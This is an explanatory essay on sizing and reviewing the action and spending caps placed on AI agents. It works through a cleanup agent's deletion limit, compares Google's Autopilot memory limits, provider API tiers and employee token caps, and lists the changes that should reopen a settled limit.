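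When a person approves an agent's runs, the results depend on the reviewer as well as the agent. A run may have done no harm only because the reviewer removed three jobs from the agent's list before approving it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system in which agents help run scientific computations, still requires approval for every workflow submission and for riskier writes. Its designers would let the agent resubmit a repaired workflow unattended only after evidence that this works reliably without human correction. They collect failure records and user feedback to provide that evidence.

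Test results carry over only partly to real use. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that trades successfully with simulated money. Its record may show that it can build a strategy and respect a limit, but not how it would handle a partially filled order.

### Changes that help sooner than waiting

The expected damage per run is *p* times the number of actions a faulty run can take times the loss per action. Waiting improves only the estimate of *p*. After 3,000 clean runs, an operator needs 27,000 more to make the upper bound on *p* ten times lower, which takes the cleanup agent about three years.

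The other two factors can change within days. Under the earlier refilling budget of 20 an hour, responding within 15 minutes instead of eight hours cuts the largest loss from 180 jobs to 25. Supporting an equal reduction through *p* would take a record of more than 21,000 runs, up from 3,000. Delaying each deletion for a day lets owners recover 90% of wrongly chosen jobs, which cuts the loss to a tenth.

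An operator can also test these changes on demand, without waiting for 3,000 hours of normal operation. A script can suspend and restore 300 test jobs in a day. If every restore works, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% would fail under the same conditions. The operator can plant a harmless fault at 3 a.m. to measure how long the on-call engineer takes to respond.

### One cycle for the deletion agent

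Suppose the cleanup agent may delete 20 jobs an hour, with the count resetting on the hour. Each wrongly deleted job costs $500 to rerun, and each blocked deletion costs $5 of somebody's time. The software logs the agent's full list of unused jobs and counts each job in the hour when it first appears. The engineer who runs the cluster is responsible for the limit and reviews it after four weeks.

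| Input | After four weeks |
|---|---|
| Hourly runs | 672 |
| Hours with refusals | 54 |
| Hours that really needed more than 20 deletions | 47 (7.0%) |
| Known incidents | None |
| Time to respond in a drill | 15 minutes by day, 8 hours at night |

In the other seven hours with refusals, the agent had listed jobs that were already shutting down, so the engineers fix its filter. The remaining refusals show that a limit of 20 is too low for the work, since the agent needs a higher one in 5% to 9% of hours.

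They don't show that a higher cap is safe. With the earlier experience of one failure in 1,000 runs, the estimate of *p* is 1 in 1,672, and the best cap blocks about 6% of good hours, close to what the present cap blocks. If *p* is at its 95% limit of 0.45%, the best cap would block 45% of good hours. The engineer keeps the cap at 20 and changes the system.

The software now suspends each job for 24 hours before deleting it, and the first refusal pages someone at any hour. Engineers have suspended and resumed 100 test jobs without a failure. A wrongly chosen job now costs about $50 in delay if its owner resumes it in time. The best cap would block 0.6% of good hours under the prior estimate and 4.5% under the 95% limit. Both rates are below 7%, so the engineer can raise the cap. According to the logged lists, a cap of 30 would have blocked 1.5% of hours, and the engineer chooses that cap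 for four weeks.

The largest possible loss falls even though the cap has risen. Before the change, a fault at night could use nine hourly allowances before anyone responded, deleting 180 jobs at a cost of $90,000. Now a fault can use at most two, which happens if it starts just before the count resets. It would then suspend 60 jobs at a cost of $3,000, as long as the owners can resume them.

Three weeks after the review, the filter breaks and selects 200 jobs. The agent suspends 30, and the next request triggers a page. Twelve minutes later, an engineer stops the agent and sets the cap to zero. Owners resume 29 of the jobs, but one has to start again, and the total loss is $1,950. The next day, the engineers change the software so that an empty filter selects no jobs instead of all of them.

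The record now contains one fault in 1,176 runs, or two in 2,176 counting the earlier experience. At the observed loss of $65 per job, the best cap blocks about 1.2% of good hours. The engineer restores the cap of 30 because the fault was about as likely and as costly as assumed when the cap was set. If ten of the 30 jobs had been lost, the loss would have averaged $200 per job and the best cap would have been about 25.

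### What Autopilot does automatically

Google has automated this kind of review for computing resources. A job on its internal cloud runs as many identical copies of a program, each with a memory limit. Google's software may kill a copy that exceeds its limit, so people who set limits by hand ask for much more memory than they need. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that sets the limits from past usage.

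Its simpler version works in four steps:

1. The software records the peak memory use of each copy every five minutes.
2. It gives recent records more weight. For memory, the weight halves every 48 hours, so a week-old record counts for about 9% of a new one.
3. It picks a statistic that suits the job, such as the recent maximum for jobs that tolerate almost no failures, or the 98th percentile, weighted by load, for jobs that tolerate a few.
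4. It adds a margin of 10% to 15% and applies the highest recommendation from the past hour.

Limits set this way rise quickly and fall slowly. A second version uses machine learning to choose among many variants of the method. It scores each variant on how often usage would have exceeded the limit, how much capacity would have gone unused and how often the limit would have changed.

| How people or software set the limit | Average share of the limit unused | Days without an out-of-memory event |
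|---|---|---|
| By hand, hard limit | 60% | About 98.7% |
| By hand, soft limit | 46% | 97.5% |
| Autopilot, simpler version | 31% | Over 99.5% |
| Autopilot, machine learning | 23% | Over 99.5% |

(In this table, a soft limit is one that Google's software enforces only when a machine runs short of memory.)

Jobs on Autopilot wasted less memory and had fewer failures than jobs on manual limits. Jobs weren't randomly assigned, though, and hard-to-predict ones may have stayed on manual limits. Rzadca and colleagues therefore also followed 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot. From the month before the switch to the month after, the unused share of memory fell from 75% to 20%, and days with an out-of-memory event fell from 348 to 48. Almost all of these jobs moved from hard to soft limits at the same time, which may explain some of the drop in failures.

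People rarely revised limits they had set themselves. In a sample of 10,000 manually managed jobs, they made 334 changes in a month. This is good evidence for putting review dates on limits, or for automating limits on tokens, computing time and memory.

### Why the same method fails for harmful actions

Autopilot sets a job's limit from its past usage, whether or not the job needed that much. In one of Google's examples, a fault in a new release made a program use more and more memory. The job had a manual limit, so its copies began to fail and the monitoring system paged the engineers. Rzadca and colleagues point out that Autopilot would probably have raised the limit, giving the engineers more time to find the fault. Raising the limit is helpful with memory because using more does little harm while the machine has some to spare.

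Raising a limit on deletions in the same way would make an accident worse. Suppose the cap starts at 20 deletions an hour, and a rule sets each new cap 15% above the most deletions in any recent hour. If a broken filter causes the agent to use the full cap every hour, the cap reaches about 60 after eight hours. In a day the agent could delete about 3,700 jobs, compared with 480 under a fixed cap.

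Autopilot also has better information than most action budgets provide. Once it has measured an hour's memory use, it can calculate how any other limit would have performed, except in the rare cases when a copy hit the limit. Usage records for a capped action often don't show how many more actions the agent needed, and they never show the harm done by a wrong deletion. Software can safely lower a deletion cap, or adjust it under a ceiling that a person has set, but a person must decide whether to raise the ceiling.

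A prepaid account that refills itself has the same weakness. In August 2026, Mint reported on Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, whose account bought another $1,000 of tokens whenever its balance ran out. He discovered at dinner that a weekend session with a coding agent had cost him $1,000. The purchases didn't need his approval, so the agent could keep running after the balance ran out. Many of his employees, by contrast, hit limits and have to ask for more. Jenkins blamed much of his spending on the agent's mistakes, and a budget should stop such runs. Allowing one automatic purchase a week and requiring approval for any more would have limited his spending while keeping the convenience of automatic refills.

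### Limits that rise with an account's history

Model providers raise their customers' spending limits automatically. OpenAI bases its tiers on total purchases, according to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, while Anthropic uses an account's usage history and standing.

| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Free | $100 | An eligible country |
| OpenAI Build | $500 | $5 in purchases |
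| OpenAI Launch | $5,000 | $100 in purchases |
| OpenAI Grow | $200,000 | $500 in purchases |
| Anthropic Evaluation | Below the Start tier | New accounts, or accounts with little history |
| Anthropic Start | $500 | History and standing |
| Anthropic Build | $1,000 | History and standing |
| Anthropic Scale | $200,000 | History and standing |

No deposit moves an Anthropic customer up a tier. Customers can ask for higher limits once they use at least half of their current ones, according to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*

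These steps are very large for an action budget. An OpenAI customer who has bought $500 of credit may spend $200,000 a month, and an earlier version of OpenAI's page listed the requirement as $1,000 in payments. The providers want to prevent abuse and share capacity fairly. Payment history is reasonable evidence for those purposes, but it doesn't show that the customer's agents delete the right jobs. A company that relies on its tier to contain a runaway bill can also lose that protection without deciding to, because the tier rises automatically. Both providers let customers set a lower limit of their own, which is the one to rely on.

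OpenAI also advises customers who send at least a million input tokens a minute to increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that rate, traffic can grow about fivefold in an hour. This pace suits servers, which show strain within minutes, but an operator may need weeks to find out whether an agent deleted the wrong jobs.

### Caps on what employees spend

Employers have begun to cap AI spending per person. Apple is limiting its engineers to $200 a day and may reduce the allowance for other staff to $25, according to a November 2026 Bloomberg report cited in Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*. Anthropic reports that 90% of business users of Claude Code spend less than $30 per active day. If Apple's engineers spend similar amounts, their cap would rarely stop ordinary work.

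PMG, an American media agency, has a lower daily cap of $50. Employees who reach it more than once may get a larger budget or advice on using different models. This is a sensible way to treat repeated refusals of any kind, since they can result from either real need or waste. At Brainlabs, another agency, department heads review the work of employees who have spent their allowance, and those whose work is good move to the next tier.

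API tiers and staff caps control cost, not harm. Good output from $50 of spending is a reason to allow $100, but it doesn't show what an agent might do if allowed to delete twice as many jobs.

### What should reopen a settled limit

A limit is based on estimates of need, failure rate, loss and response time. Some changes make one or more of these estimates outdated before the next scheduled review.

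| Change | What the operator has to estimate again |
|---|---|
| New model or new instructions | Need and failure rate |
| New tool or wider access | Loss per action, and often the failure rate |
| New users or new kinds of task | Need and failure rate |
| Changes to on-call cover or backups | Response time and loss per action |
| An incident | All four |

AWS recommends a cost review before a team adds expensive tools, upgrades a model or gives an agent more autonomy. These changes also call for a review of the harm the agent could do. *Soei* (2026) proposes a system for recording what coding agents do and why. The system would automatically demote an agent if, for example, a model upgrade pushed one of its error measures past a threshold. Under *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, expired evidence cannot support a promotion.

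An agent's record on one kind of action shouldn't raise its limit on another. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without counting evidence from one class toward another. For example, a thousand correct deletions of idle jobs show little about whether the agent can be trusted to restart a database.

Frequent model changes limit how low a failure rate an operator can establish from a clean record. If the operator switches models every two months, the hourly cleanup agent completes about 1,440 runs with each one. Even a perfect record over those runs only shows that the failure rate is below about 0.2%. Discarding the runs from earlier models would be wasteful, since much of the surrounding software stays the same. The operator could replay old tasks on the new model in a test environment, and count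 1,000 old runs as, say, 200 new ones when estimating *p*. The discount is a guess, but it should be larger when the new model behaves differently in the replay.

### Raising slowly, cutting quickly or holding still

Raising a cap slowly and cutting it quickly makes sense when a wrong increase can do permanent damage and a wrong cut only creates work for a few days. But if the cleanup agent normally needs eight deletions an hour, cutting its cap to zero costs about $960 a day in human time. If another fault could cost $90,000, the cut is worth making even when the chance of a repeat that day is only a little over 1%. If jobs are recoverable and the largest loss is $3,000, the chance has to be at least 32%. The chance is probably that high while a known fault remains unrepaired, but not after a vague complaint that turns out to be a false alarm.

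A cap can swing back and forth if a team is quick to both raise and lower it. The team might cut it to 10 after each alarm and return it to 30 after each week of complaints, without learning which limit was right. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* suggests preventing this with waiting periods and a minimum time under observation before a promotion. Separate thresholds for raising and lowering the cap also help. For example, a team could raise the cap if it has blocked more than 5% of good runs for four weeks, lower it if it has blocked fewer than 1%, and otherwise leave it alone.

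Keeping a cap stable lets people plan around it and compare usage records over time. But caps need a review date, because without one they can go unchanged long after they stop fitting. People rarely changed Google's manual limits, and about half of the memory went unused. Caps on tokens and computing time can therefore change weekly, or automatically within a ceiling. A cap on deletions can usually stay the same for a quarter, unless there is an incident, someone changes the agent, or an engineer finds a way to make the deletions easier to undo. Reviewing it more often would gain little, because a quarter adds only about 2,200 hourly runs to the evidence on failures.
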